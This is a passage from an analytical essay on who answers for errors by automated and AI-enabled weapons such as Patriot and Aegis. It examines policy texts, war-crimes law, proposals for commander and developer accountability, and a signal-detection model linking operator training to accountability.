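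In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum on counter-drone weapons that makes officials answer for delay. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that every approval step must have a responsible owner and a deadline, and that an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation. Hegseth also told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. The memorandum addresses approvals and leaves the rules for using these weapons unchanged. It also counts a delivery as a success only if operators are trained to use the equipment lawfully and safely. But people tend to avoid choices they will have to defend, so requiring a signed explanation for a rejection gives an official who doubts whether crews are ready a personal reason to approve the weapon anyway.

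### The Political Declaration and JSP 936

The Political Declaration mentions automation bias, which the directive does not, and this is an important improvement for operators. States that endorse it agree that people who use military AI, or approve its use, should be trained well enough to understand what the systems can and can't do, so that they can make judgments that fit the situation and the risk of automation bias is reduced. The declaration covers military AI in general, so this includes officers who approve targets that software has proposed.

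The declaration addresses accountability separately from training. It states that military use of AI needs to be accountable and should take place within a responsible human chain of command. Another measure calls for senior officials to oversee high-consequence systems. A state that held an officer accountable without having provided the training would therefore be following one measure while ignoring another.

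Even that would have few consequences, because the declaration is not legally binding, its measures use "should", and it creates no inspectors, court or penalties. China and Russia have not endorsed it. Its value depends on governments copying the training measure into rules that their own forces must obey.

The British armed forces and the Ministry of Defence must follow the policy in Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. It turns five ethical principles that the ministry published in 2022 into requirements for people who buy, build and use AI. It also requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers to oversee responsible AI, so that someone above the operator has the job of finding problems.

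The principle on responsibility requires the ministry to establish clearly who is responsible for an AI system and how they control it throughout its life. The ministry's explanation adds that the ministry must state the limits of that control, and that responsibility can extend beyond the team using the system to other parts of the ministry and to the companies that build it. Of all these documents, this one comes closest to describing the moral crumple zone. If officials have written down that a crew can't check a label in the time available, they will find it harder to blame the crew for not checking it.

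JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's policy on AI, requires personnel to understand AI systems well enough for their role, and requires designers to make that understanding possible. Officials could apply this principle together with the one on responsibility by asking whether a person named as responsible understands the system well enough to accept the job. However, the policy does not state that a lack of training reduces an operator's responsibility. The ministry also enforces the policy itself, and an injured civilian could not simply sue over a breach.

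### The UN text and the conference of November 2026

The UN's expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2019 the group adopted guiding principles. One is that humans must keep responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. Another is that accountability should be ensured through a responsible chain of human command. Under these principles, a crew could not excuse itself by blaming the computer, but the principles do not divide responsibility between the crew and the people who gave it the computer.

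The group's 2023 report added the operator's working conditions, calling on states, where necessary, to limit a weapon's targets and the duration, area and scale of its operation, and to give operators appropriate training and instructions. By 2025 the group was negotiating a working draft based on "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Adding "control" matters because an operator can form a sound judgement and have no means of acting on it. But "context-appropriate" leaves the same question open as "appropriate" in the American directive. The draft concerned weapons that carry out an attack without human intervention in choosing or engaging the target, so it would not necessarily protect an officer who spends a few seconds approving each target.

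The treaty's members had to decide what to do with this work at a review conference in Geneva. The conference ended early on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that countries instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement". The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to a recent General Assembly committee resolution in which 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument.

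The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so wide support is not enough to adopt binding rules. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays a Reuters report, about 100 countries wanted such rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. As a result, no treaty yet requires states to train operators of autonomous weapons in the particular faults of those weapons. Even a binding protocol would probably place duties on states and leave each one to discipline its own crews.

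The Red Cross wants a treaty that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restrict the rest. A ban on unpredictable weapons would help operators more than another general statement that humans are responsible, because nobody can teach a crew when to doubt a weapon if its designers can't foresee how it will behave.

### What a war crime requires

Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a person is normally criminally responsible only if they acted with both intent and knowledge. A person intends a result if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. The war crime of attacking civilians requires intentionally directing an attack at them. A separate war crime covers attacks on lawful targets, but only if the attacker knew that the harm to civilians would be clearly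 excessive.

An operator who trusts a faulty system may meet neither requirement. Suppose a battery's screen labels an airliner as a missile and the operator believes it. The operator means to destroy the target but does not mean to attack civilians. Under the statute, a mistake about the facts excludes responsibility if it removes the intent or knowledge that the crime requires. The mistake need not be reasonable, although judges are less likely to believe that someone honestly made an absurd one. On the Navy's account of the Vincennes, Captain Rogers thought he was firing at an F-14, so he would have had the same defence.

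The attack might still break the law of war, which requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets. The state may then owe an apology or compensation even though no individual has committed a crime, which is one source of the responsibility gap.

Friendly fire normally falls outside war crimes law, which mainly protects civilians, prisoners and others in enemy hands. The Patriot crews of 2003 and the captain of the Gettysburg would have answered under their own country's military law, which can punish carelessness as well as intentional wrongdoing. In the United States, simple neglect can be enough to convict someone of dereliction of duty, and "culpable negligence", a more serious carelessness about the lives of others, can be enough for involuntary manslaughter.

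American military law also directly links training to guilt. Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, a person who failed to perform a duty is not derelict if the failure came from ineptitude rather than wilfulness, negligence or culpable inefficiency. Its example is a recruit who tries hard throughout rifle training but fails to qualify. A crew that did its best with poor training can make a similar argument, but this is harder for the officers responsible for the training if they knew what it left out.

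### When an operator ignores a known risk

The harder case is an operator who suspects that the system may be wrong and fires anyway. Courts disagree about whether this can be a war crime. In the 2009 case of the Congolese militia leader Jean-Pierre Bemba, judges at the International Criminal Court read its statute as excluding recklessness. The accused had to know that the result was virtually certain, not just accept a risk of it. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took a broader view in its 2003 judgment of Stanislav Galić, a general who had commanded the siege of Sarajevo. It held that attacking civilians "wilfully" included doing so recklessly, but not negligently.

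This choice could change a verdict, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a captain knows that his IFF equipment misses half of all replies from airliners, and that half of the tracks approaching his ship are airliners and half are missiles, which never reply. Out of 100 tracks, 25 airliners and 50 missiles would stay silent, so a silent track has a one-in-three chance of being an airliner. If he fires at a silent track and kills an airliner's passengers, the reading in Bemba's case would clear him because he was far from certain of that result. Under the Yugoslav tribunal's approach, a prosecutor could argue that he was reckless. The court would still have to consider whether he had time for another check and what would have happened to his crew if the track had been a missile.

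Knowing about a fault therefore increases an operator's exposure to punishment. Captains can be reckless about an IFF that fails half the time only if they know it is unreliable. This is fair to the individual, but it gives sailors a reason not to read the fault log and services a reason not to teach crews about faults, since uninformed crews are harder to convict. Courts can limit this by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but that doesn't apply to crews whose service kept them uninformed.

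Ordinary criminal law sometimes goes further than war crimes law. In 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men of murder for their part in deploying the missile that destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17. The court accepted that the missile crew might have mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft, but this did not excuse the men because they were not lawful combatants and had no right to shoot down any aircraft. Prosecutors had not charged the crew members who fired, so the court convicted only people who were away from the console. After Iran's forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner in 2020, an Iranian military court gave the heaviest sentence to the commander of the missile unit. Victims' families rejected that trial as a sham.

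### What superiors answer for

Under the Rome Statute, a military commander can be guilty of crimes that subordinates commit, even without ordering them. The commander must have had effective control over the forces and failed to exercise it properly. The commander must also have known, or should have known in the circumstances, that the forces were committing crimes or about to do so, and must have failed to take all necessary and reasonable steps to prevent or punish the crimes. The "should have known" standard is lower than the one for the operator, so a commander can be convicted for a kind of negligence that would not convict the person who fired.

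However, this rule applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. A weapon is not a subordinate and can't commit a crime. If an operator honestly believed a false target label, the commander had no crime to prevent, however careless he was about training. The rule would cover an officer who learned that a crew was knowingly firing at airliners and did nothing. It would rarely apply to engineers or company managers, who have no control over the troops. A commander can also be guilty directly, for instance by ordering the use of a weapon that he knows will hit civilians, but prosecutors then have to prove his own intent and knowledge.

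The International Criminal Court can act only where it has jurisdiction and national authorities are unwilling or unable to act. The United States is not a member, so American officers would usually face American investigators and courts-martial. Prosecutors could charge a senior officer with dereliction for neglecting a specific duty to train crews, without having to show that anyone committed a war crime. They would need to identify the officer and the duty, which is difficult when many people made the relevant decisions over nearly twenty years, as with Patriot.

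## Proposals to hold commanders and developers responsible

A prosecutor who wanted to charge someone over Patriot's training would first have to determine whose duty it was to teach operators about the system's known errors. Several recent proposals would assign such duties in advance. The main duty would fall on people who make decisions before an engagement, such as the commander who releases a weapon or the company that builds it, and the operator would have a smaller one.

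Deveraux's *A Human-Centric Framework* (2026), a monograph for the US Army War College, sets out conditions that a commander should meet before releasing an autonomous weapon. Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) suggests that commanders sign an "advance control directive" recording what a system may do while nobody can supervise it. DiNapoli, an Army lawyer, argues in *The End of the Loop* (2026) that the Pentagon should require "meaningful human control" of AI in targeting, which people could exercise in designing a system as well as in running it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed in April 2026 that Congress require AI systems to pass certification before the Pentagon awards a contract.

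| Proposal | Who would answer | For what | At which moment | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deveraux | The commander who authorises release, supported by certified planners | The choice of weapon, area, targets and time limits | Mission planning | The order, a checklist and an investigation of the whole mission |
| Devitt | The commander who signs the directive | What the system does, or fails to do, while out of contact | Before deployment, after rehearsal in simulation | The directive and the record of how the commander prepared it |
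| DiNapoli | Whoever controlled the part that went wrong | That part | Any stage from design to supervision | Records that let investigators trace the error |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | The developer | Showing where the system works and where it fails | Before the contract | Test results and a "model card" |

### Deciding at the planning stage

Deveraux thinks the debate about autonomous weapons focuses too much on the last seconds before a strike. He argues that a human is always in control, because people design the weapon, give it a mission and choose where and when to use it. He complains that Directive 3000.09 covers development at length but gives commanders little guidance on use. He would replace the directive's standard of "appropriate" judgment with a test that a commander can pass or fail. Under that test, if a staff trained and certified on the weapon has planned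 a lawful attack and a commander with release authority has approved it, people have exercised enough judgment and nobody needs to approve each shot.

Release authority would depend on the weapon. A division or joint task force might control systems that seek targets deep in enemy territory, while a brigade or battalion could release less controversial ones. The planning checklist would cover flight paths, engagement areas and how long a system may operate without human contact. In one of Deveraux's scenarios, armed drones circle over a stretch of ground as an "aerial minefield", and the order lets them attack only armoured or tracked vehicles. If a drone destroyed a farmer's tracked excavator, investigators would start with the order and ask whether the commander should have expected such machines in the area.

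The Pentagon has used this kind of reasoning to reject a weapon. In the 1990s the Air Force and Army developed a small munition that would search an area and choose its own targets. It passed its tests, but according to Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary whom Deveraux quotes, defense leaders never fielded it. They thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high, especially over larger areas and longer flights.

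Devitt is more concerned with whether commanders understand what they are approving. The proposal is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients record the treatments they would refuse once they can no longer decide for themselves. Some weapons act too fast for a person to follow, and others do so little for so long that attention fades. Devitt would have commanders rehearse with both in simulations run at a human pace, by slowing down a cyber defence or speeding up a long undersea patrol. Commanders would also have to decide when the system should do nothing, including whether an autonomous vessel should pass by a stranded boat if it could help only by revealing its position.

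The Aegis doctrine statements are already a form of advance instruction, and rehearsal could help crews learn how those statements interact.

Devitt's conditions for moral responsibility also protect commanders. A commander who is given partial information to serve someone's agenda does not become morally responsible by signing. By this standard, an officer who put Patriot in automatic mode in 2003 without hearing about the Army's test results would have had a good excuse.

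### How the flaws get into the software

A careful plan can still fail if the software misleads its users, and Jeffrey Ding argues in *Machine Failing* that the Pentagon's way of buying software makes this more likely. Under the usual "waterfall" method, officials settle the requirements first, and a contractor then designs, builds and tests the product in that order. Operators try it only near the end, when changes are slow and expensive. They may find the display confusing or use the system in ways the programmers never expected, and even known faults may go unfixed. One study of military aviation accidents attributed 70 to 90 percent of safety-relevant decisions to the concept stage, before building began.

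Ding's simplest example comes from the 1991 Gulf War, when a Patriot failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia. The Patriot's software had a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

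His four main cases are the Vincennes, the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, the USS John McCain and the 2021 airlift from Kabul. On the Vincennes, he connects the missing altitude display to a Pentagon software standard that made it hard for designers and users to revise the specifications together. The official report mentions Captain Rogers more than 70 times but never mentions RCA, which built Aegis. For Patriot, he cites Hawley, who recalled testing an early control panel so sensitive that "an insect could land on it even and change the settings". The Army fielded the panel anyway, partly because it had already spent the money.

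The McCain's steering controls are the clearest case of a design that contributed to human error. As DiNapoli recounts, the ship was in a backup mode that let other stations take over the steering without the helm's agreement. Control moved to a neighbouring station by accident, the crew became confused, and the ship turned into the path of a tanker. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the touch-screen system's design had made the crew's errors more likely. The Navy charged the captain with homicide and the chief petty officer responsible for training on the system with dereliction. DiNapoli quotes a ProPublica report that nobody who developed or deployed the technology had faced any known consequences.

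Ding's contrasting case is the Kabul airlift, which used software from Kessel Run, an Air Force programme that develops its products in short cycles and revises them based on user feedback. Ding takes the software's performance as evidence that this approach reduces the risk of accidents.

The four cases don't show how much difference the waterfall method makes. Most American military software of the period was developed that way, so most accidents would involve waterfall software even if the method had no effect on safety. The one success also involved planning an airlift, a very different task from identifying a missile. The details within each case are more convincing. An engineer asked for a better altitude display years before the Vincennes incident, and the Army's tests exposed Patriot's misclassifications before the war. In both cases someone knew about the problem early enough, but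 the development process did not lead to a fix.

### What a developer could answer for

Even if bad design helped cause an accident, the contractor may not be at fault, because it may have built exactly what the government ordered. Ding's theory therefore points as much to the officials who fixed the requirements too early as to the company that met them.

American law also makes contractors hard to sue. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for design defects if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not. The waterfall method starts with approved specifications, which helps a contractor meet the first condition. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), relatives of people killed on Iran Air 655 sued the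 US government and companies involved in building Aegis. A federal appeals court rejected the suit, holding that nobody owes a duty of care to the people at whom the military directs force in an authorised combat operation.

If courts rarely hold developers liable, the government has more influence over them before it signs a contract than afterward. Americans for Responsible Innovation would impose requirements at that stage because it regards brittle and opaque AI as "upstream design problems, not operator problems". A developer would have to show that its system met standards for privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability. It would also have to provide a model card listing the training data and its gaps, the test conditions, the known failures and the uses for which the system should not be fielded.

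The Pentagon's Maven software shows why a card could help. According to the group, the training data for its image recognition at first represented only the wars in Afghanistan and the Middle East. The software was of little use for following refugees in Ukraine in 2022 until the training data included satellite images of that country. With a card, commanders would have known about the gap before they tried to use the software there.

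A card could also make it easier to assign blame. If the developer disclosed a fault and an officer ignored it, the officer would bear more responsibility. If the developer knew of a fault and left it off the card, it could lose the protection that *Boyle* gives to contractors who warn the government. But the proposal includes no penalty for an inaccurate card, so its force would depend on what officials wrote into each contract.

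Certifying a system before the contract may also conflict with Ding's findings. Few soldiers have used the system at that stage, so the certificate could become another early document that nobody revises. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that fielding a system largely fixes the conditions for overseeing it. That describes waterfall software well, but modern AI systems can change with every update, so a developer would need to renew the certificate after each major change and include what operators had reported.

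### When the situation does not match the plan

Devitt gives some of the best evidence against advance instructions. Hospitals have used advance care directives for more than 40 years, but a large body of research has found little connection between them and the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, and no conversation can cover every combination of illness and treatment. War is probably harder to plan for, since the enemy is trying to make the plan fail. Devitt also cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led British forces to disaster.

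Devitt replies that commanders can restrict a machine to the functions they are able to plan for, and that it will not depart from what they agreed. Deveraux adds that a weapon that finds no target within its limits can return to base or destroy itself. These answers work for a system that reaches the limits of its instructions, but not for one that wrongly classifies something as a permitted target. For instance, an order to fire only at anti-radiation missiles would still have allowed the shot at the Tornado.

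Rehearsal might have helped more than the order itself. A commander who had simulated a day's normal landings might have seen that a descending jet could match Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. But rehearsal can reveal such a problem only if the simulation reproduces the system's real errors and somebody thinks to include friendly traffic.

The medical comparison is weaker on consent because a commander, unlike a patient, signs for what may happen to strangers. Devitt points out that commanders still risk legal responsibility and lasting moral distress. Those risks may make commanders careful, but they don't give the people near the target a say.

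### When several offices share an error

DiNapoli tests his proposal on an imaginary drone. A commander sends it to kill a man aged 30 to 40 in a blue hat in a small area, and it kills a civilian. If many men there fitted the description, or the real target had no hat, the commander and the intelligence staff are mainly responsible. If the drone mistook a yellow hat for a blue one, responsibility may lie with its designers and testers. If the drone could never tell blue from yellow and the commander didn't know, responsibility perhaps lies with the people who trained its operators.

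The answers are easy to reach because each version contains a single error. The Gettysburg shootdown involved several failures, including faulty IFF, cancelled exercises, an uninformed watch and an admiral's staff that gave no order to stop. Each office could truthfully have said that the jet would not have been shot down if another had done its job. DiNapoli writes that accountability "naturally flows" once a state has ensured meaningful control, but he concedes in a footnote that responsibility may be hard to determine in practice and that any inquiry needs good records.

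Records may not be enough for AI systems whose developers can't fully explain them. DiNapoli argues that people can learn how such a system behaves by testing it extensively, much as Johannes Kepler described the motion of the planets before Isaac Newton explained it. The comparison holds while conditions stay similar, but an enemy may change its behaviour to deceive a targeting system.

He also argues that less control at one stage requires more at another, so a weapon that nobody will supervise needs stricter testing. The rule is sensible, but it requires someone with the authority to compare the stages and refuse the weapon if their combined control is too low. Otherwise, designers can assume that operators will catch errors, while operators assume that testing has removed them.

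Deveraux deals with the problem partly by naming one commander for each release. After an accident, investigators with technical expertise would examine the whole mission, and developers and trainers would learn from their findings through a database like the one the military uses for aviation accidents. He does not think a commander or operator must always lose their job over an error. But if completing a checklist counts as sufficient judgment, a commander who completes it may be able to approve a bad plan without being held responsible. To prevent this, investigators would have to judge the quality of the planning as well as its completeness.

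### Someone still has to act

Even when people make decisions in advance, someone must still be able to stop a weapon once it has gone wrong. The Red Cross has questioned whether control during development and deployment can make up for little or no control while a weapon selects and attacks its targets. Deveraux's framework is least helpful on this point. He treats Patriot and Aegis as an accepted form of human-machine teamwork that needs no further evaluation, despite what he calls "numerous high-profile incidents". In his scenario for defending ground troops, a certified operator watches a swarm of small drones on a tablet and can end the mission. The commander may release the operator from that job if the enemy is about to overrun the unit. Deveraux accepts the added risk because a unit in that position can't wait for the same certainty.

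Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a law that guarantees a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous system kills. Its paper cites research suggesting that people can't form even a minimal picture of a situation in under about three seconds and that they gain little after about seven. But one of the two studies it cites tested drivers in a laboratory. The group says operators also need training and clear displays.

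The rule would have changed little in the best-known accidents. The crew that shot down the Tornado already had about a minute to decide, according to the RAF board, and Captain Rogers had more than three minutes. Commanders could also waive the rule if they notified Congress, and it would exempt defensive systems that must fire without delay, which could include Patriot and Aegis when used against missiles. It would have more effect on new weapons that search for targets on the ground, where a delay of a few seconds usually does less harm.

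DiNapoli also responds to a broader objection from Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter, who argue that people will have neither the time nor the ability to assess the data behind AI-enabled weapons. He compares the supervisor to a conductor, who does not have to play every instrument. A person supervising a swarm can't judge each drone's decision but can stop the swarm when the results look wrong. This supervision limits how often an error repeats, but it comes too late to protect the first victim.

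The supervisor must also be willing to intervene. Devitt warns that people who can't keep up with a fast system may avoid intervening, even when things are going badly, for fear of being blamed for the outcome. Holding the commander responsible for the plan might reduce that fear, but an operator who stops a weapon and lets a real missile through would still have to explain the decision.

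## The case for designing accountability and training together

Operators who may have to explain either failing to fire at a missile or firing at a friendly aircraft can try to get better at telling the two apart. They can also bias their decisions against whichever mistake would be harder to explain. Biasing decisions takes no skill, so a military service that tightens accountability without improving training will tend to see more of it.

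The argument for designing the two together runs as follows:

1. Having to answer for a decision affects how hard operators check the machine and which mistake they fear more.
2. Checking catches the machine's errors only if operators have the skill, information and time to recognise them, and a way to intervene.
3. Operators who lack these can still protect themselves by firing more or less readily, which reduces one mistake by increasing the other.
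4. Operators who have the skill but no duty to use it tend to defer to the machine.
5. A service therefore can't set accountability well without knowing how skilled its crews are, or get the full value of training without deciding what crews will answer for.

The evidence that accountability makes people check harder is mixed, since accountability had this effect on students in a flight simulator but made no significant difference to professional pilots. The list of what checking requires is much less in doubt. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) reach a similar list for people who oversee AI. These people need the power to avert the harm, enough knowledge to choose the right action, enough self-control to carry it out, and the intention to do so. Sterz and colleagues add that the first three are together enough to make someone morally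 responsible. If they are right, most of the changes that would make it fair to blame a crew would also make the crew better at preventing harm.

The claim about skilled people deferring is the weakest. The West Point cadets were better than the public at recognising aircraft and followed wrong advice less often, although nobody had told them they would have to justify their answers. Skilled people may therefore do some checking anyway. But the cadets took a short survey, and Hawley notes that operators who leave the work to automation for long periods can lose their skills.

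The case for designing accountability and training together also requires that the value of one depend on the other. If their benefits simply added up, a service could improve each separately. Tan and Kao (1999), in *Accountability effects on auditors' performance*, tested this in auditors and found that accountability did not help with simple tasks. On moderately complex tasks it helped auditors who knew the subject well, and on the most complex ones it helped those who had both knowledge and problem-solving ability. This is close to what the argument predicts, but the study did not involve weapon operators, and *Accountability, Task Characteristics and Audit Judgments* cites a 1997 experiment in which the effect of accountability did not depend on how complex the task was.

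### An illustration from signal detection theory

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of decisions made on uncertain evidence. It measures separately how well people can tell two things apart and how much evidence they want before they act. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply it to people who look for errors in an AI system's output. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the argument.

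Suppose an operator reduces everything known about an ambiguous track to one score, which is higher the more the track looks like a missile. Friendly aircraft average 0 and missiles average d′ ("d-prime"). In both groups, the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If d′ is small, the two curves overlap heavily and the operator can hardly tell friend from threat. The operator fires when the score passes a threshold. In this simple model, training raises d′ and accountability moves the threshold.

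Suppose the service will tolerate shots at 10 percent of the friendly aircraft among these tracks. Ten percent of a bell curve lies more than 1.28 standard deviations above its average, so the threshold has to be 1.28. For a poorly trained operator with a d′ of 0.5, the threshold is 0.78 above the average missile's score (1.28 − 0.5), so about 78 percent of missiles score below it and get through. For a well-trained operator with a d′ of 2, it is 0.72 below the average missile's score, and only about 24 percent get through.

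Accountability can't close that gap just by moving the threshold. If the poorly trained operator feared missing missiles enough to let through only 24 percent, he or she would have to lower the threshold to about −0.22 and would then fire at 59 percent of the friendly aircraft. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, make the same point about intelligence analysts who judge which countries are building nuclear weapons. Unless accountability improves the analysts' ability or information, they write, "all it can do is change the relative mix of errors".

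So far this shows only that skill matters. The case for joint design is that the best threshold itself depends on skill. Suppose that 80 of every 100 ambiguous tracks are friendly and 20 are missiles, and that the service considers a wrong shot and a missed missile equally bad. The operator should then fire only when the score is more than four times as likely to come from a missile as from a friendly aircraft, because friendly aircraft are four times as common. For two bell curves of equal width, this gives:

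threshold = d′/2 + ln(80/20)/d′

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The best threshold is about 3.02 for the poorly trained operator and 1.69 for the well-trained one. The poorly trained operator should almost never fire, because most tracks are friendly and the evidence is rarely clear enough to outweigh that. The table shows the results for 100 tracks when each operator uses each threshold.

| Operator | Threshold | Friendly aircraft fired at | Missiles missed | Total mistakes |
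|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly trained (d′ = 0.5) | 3.02 | 0.1 | 19.9 | 20.0 |
| Poorly trained (d′ = 0.5) | 1.69 | 3.6 | 17.7 | 21.3 |
| Well trained (d′ = 2) | 3.02 | 0.1 | 16.9 | 17.0 |
| Well trained (d′ = 2) | 1.69 | 3.6 | 7.6 | 11.2 |

Telling the poorly trained operator to fire more readily makes things slightly worse. Training the operator without changing the firing threshold removes three of the 20 mistakes, and doing both removes almost nine. A service that trained its crews well but left them as afraid of a wrong shot as before would therefore miss about two-thirds of the possible benefit.

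Armed forces already make a rough version of this adjustment. *Who Goes There*, a report on friendly fire written after the 1991 Gulf War, describes the danger of hitting one's own side as the main constraint on using air defence fighters and missiles in the same area. It also says that a good identification system could open up new tactics. Where crews can't tell friend from enemy, commanders keep the fighters and missiles apart, and better identification would let them relax that separation.

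### What the illustration leaves out

The biggest omission is time, because the score in the example arrives complete, whereas a real crew gathers evidence as the object approaches. Waiting can raise d′, as it probably would have for the crew that shot down the Tornado, but a crew that waits too long can no longer hit a real missile. Training may also help people reach the same judgement faster, which could matter more than judging better with unlimited time.

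The example also assumes that accountability only moves the threshold, but it may make people look harder too. If extra checking raised the poorly trained operator's d′ from 0.5 to 1, the share of missiles missed at the 10 percent limit would fall from 78 to 61 percent. The students' results give reason to hope for such a gain, but it depends on the operator having something useful to check.

Training affects how readily a crew fires as well as how skilled it is. Greitzer (2009) argues that combat identification training has to counter the effect of expectations, because anxious and tired soldiers tend to see what they expect. A crew that has practised only against missiles will probably fire more readily, whatever its commanders say about accountability.

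An automatic detector can also shift an operator's threshold. In *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*, 28 soldiers identified simulated people with the help of a detector that sometimes favoured hostile or friendly targets. They told friend from enemy better when the detector had highlighted a target, but they wanted more or less evidence depending on its bias. A service that adjusts accountability and training but ignores what the detector highlights may therefore get a threshold it didn't intend.

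Finally, a 10 percent error rate makes sense only for the few tracks that stay ambiguous. In Iraq in 2003, there were about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, so a crew that fired at 10 percent of all friendly flights would have shot at about 400 aircraft for each missile it faced.

### Hawley's three requirements

Hawley sets out three requirements for using highly automated weapons prudently:

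- Users accept that the system is fallible. They build up trust gradually and learn from experience which situations call for extra scrutiny.
- Users have real expertise, which they develop over time through hands-on practice with "tough cases".
- Developers can revise the requirements and the design as they learn, which the waterfall method makes difficult.

In the illustration, accepting fallibility helps a crew choose a sensible threshold for each situation, and expertise raises its d′. Better development can raise d′ for every crew at once. A working IFF system, for instance, may help a crew more than any course could. The argument therefore applies to development as well as training, since a service that spends heavily on courses while its IFF keeps failing pays a lot for a small improvement.

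Equipment and training are also hard to separate. Hawley recalls in Armed Forces Journal that changes to Patriot's design after 2003 altered how crews used the system, and therefore what they had to learn. He found the link stronger than his team had first assumed. He wants the Army to test and cost the weapon together with its crew and its place in the organisation. Under that approach, evaluators could not have set aside operators' mistakes as training issues for later, because they would have been testing the crew too.

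The "high-reliability organisation" is the more useful model for deciding who answers for a mistake, which none of the three requirements addresses. Such an organisation keeps performing well in complex and unpredictable conditions where errors can be disastrous. Kahn and colleagues trace the term to studies of aircraft carriers and recommend applying its principles to front-line AI. Hawley, who draws on work by Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, also mentions air traffic control and nuclear submarines.

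Weick and Sutcliffe describe five habits of such organisations. Their people treat small failures as warnings, distrust simple explanations, pay close attention to the front line, prepare to recover from errors, and let the person who knows most decide, whatever their rank. Hawley sums up the attitude as "intelligent wariness". In practice this changes what people answer for, so a sailor who keeps quiet about a doubtful reading is at fault even if nothing goes wrong.

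Hawley wrote in 2017 that Patriot units had never met this standard, and he doesn't think it is easy to meet. People find it hard to stay wary constantly, and several of these organisations had to create subcultures that often clashed with the larger organisation around them. Air defence is harder still because its crews may never fire in combat, whereas a carrier's deck crew handles aircraft constantly and can learn from many small errors. The US Navy applies the same rule of command responsibility to both kinds of crew, so the rule can't be what makes flight decks reliable.

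### Matching duties to means

A service could apply the argument by asking what each person involved needs before it is reasonable to hold them to a duty.

| Person | What they need first | What they can then answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Console operator | Practice with false alarms and known faults; a second source of information; a working way to stop a launch | Making the checks that time allows, and reporting doubts |
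| Officer who authorises engagements | Practice with the whole team; current fault reports; authority to change the mode | Choosing the mode, and judging the evidence available |
| Senior commander | Honest records of crews' skill and equipment faults | Putting qualified crews on watch, and restricting the weapon when faults build up |
| Trainers, testers and developers | Reports from crews; time and money for corrections | Teaching known errors, and fixing them |

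Training should mix real threats with false alarms, so that crews learn to avoid both kinds of mistake. Kahn and colleagues also recommend standards for what users must understand, and governments and organisations may need to make people requalify when a system changes. This would be a burden for systems that get frequent software updates, but without it crews would soon be certified only on an outdated version. Basic training also needs attention, since Patriot crews often arrived at an advanced training facility needing remedial lessons before they could use it, according to Armed Forces Journal.

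An operator's authority to intervene has to work in practice. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop control that doesn't work or a workplace where everyone ignores the person who objects. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, add that people need to be willing to intervene and to know how their role fits with everyone else's. They developed a template for documenting who oversees an AI system and tried it on four uses. In hiring, they found a risk that two official overseers would each leave the job to the other. Many more than two people in a warship's control room could call out that a target is friendly, so the crew should know in advance who can stop an engagement and that anyone may ask for that.

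The remaining choice is what to judge people on. Tetlock and Mellers describe how some financial firms combine process and outcome accountability. Traders can earn a great deal by being right, but they can lose their jobs for making "too much money" if they broke the firm's risk limits. An air defence service could copy this by reviewing successful engagements as well as failures, to catch lucky guesses.

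Judging people on their method has limits, though. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) reports three studies in which people made judgements from several clues. Process accountability led to better judgements than outcome accountability when each clue had a separate meaning, but not when the clues had to be read together. Identifying an aircraft is often like the second, harder task, since a missing IFF reply means one thing when the equipment works and another when it has been failing all week. Instructors therefore have to teach how the clues combine, and reviewers have to ask whether the operator understood that as well as whether they completed the checklist.

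After an accident, investigators should ask whether operators had the means to carry out their duty before asking whether they failed in it. In *The Devil You Know* (2019), Clark and McLemore, two US Navy officers who want both rigorous training and clear human accountability, suggest asking whether the AI was appropriate, whether people used it correctly, and whether it did something unexpected. A service that designed accountability and training together would also ask whether it had prepared the crew for this kind of case. In a 2025 report on civilian systems, the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS) likewise warns organisations not to use human oversight as a fall-back for assigning responsibility when systems fail.

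### Why the Army and the Navy can't settle it

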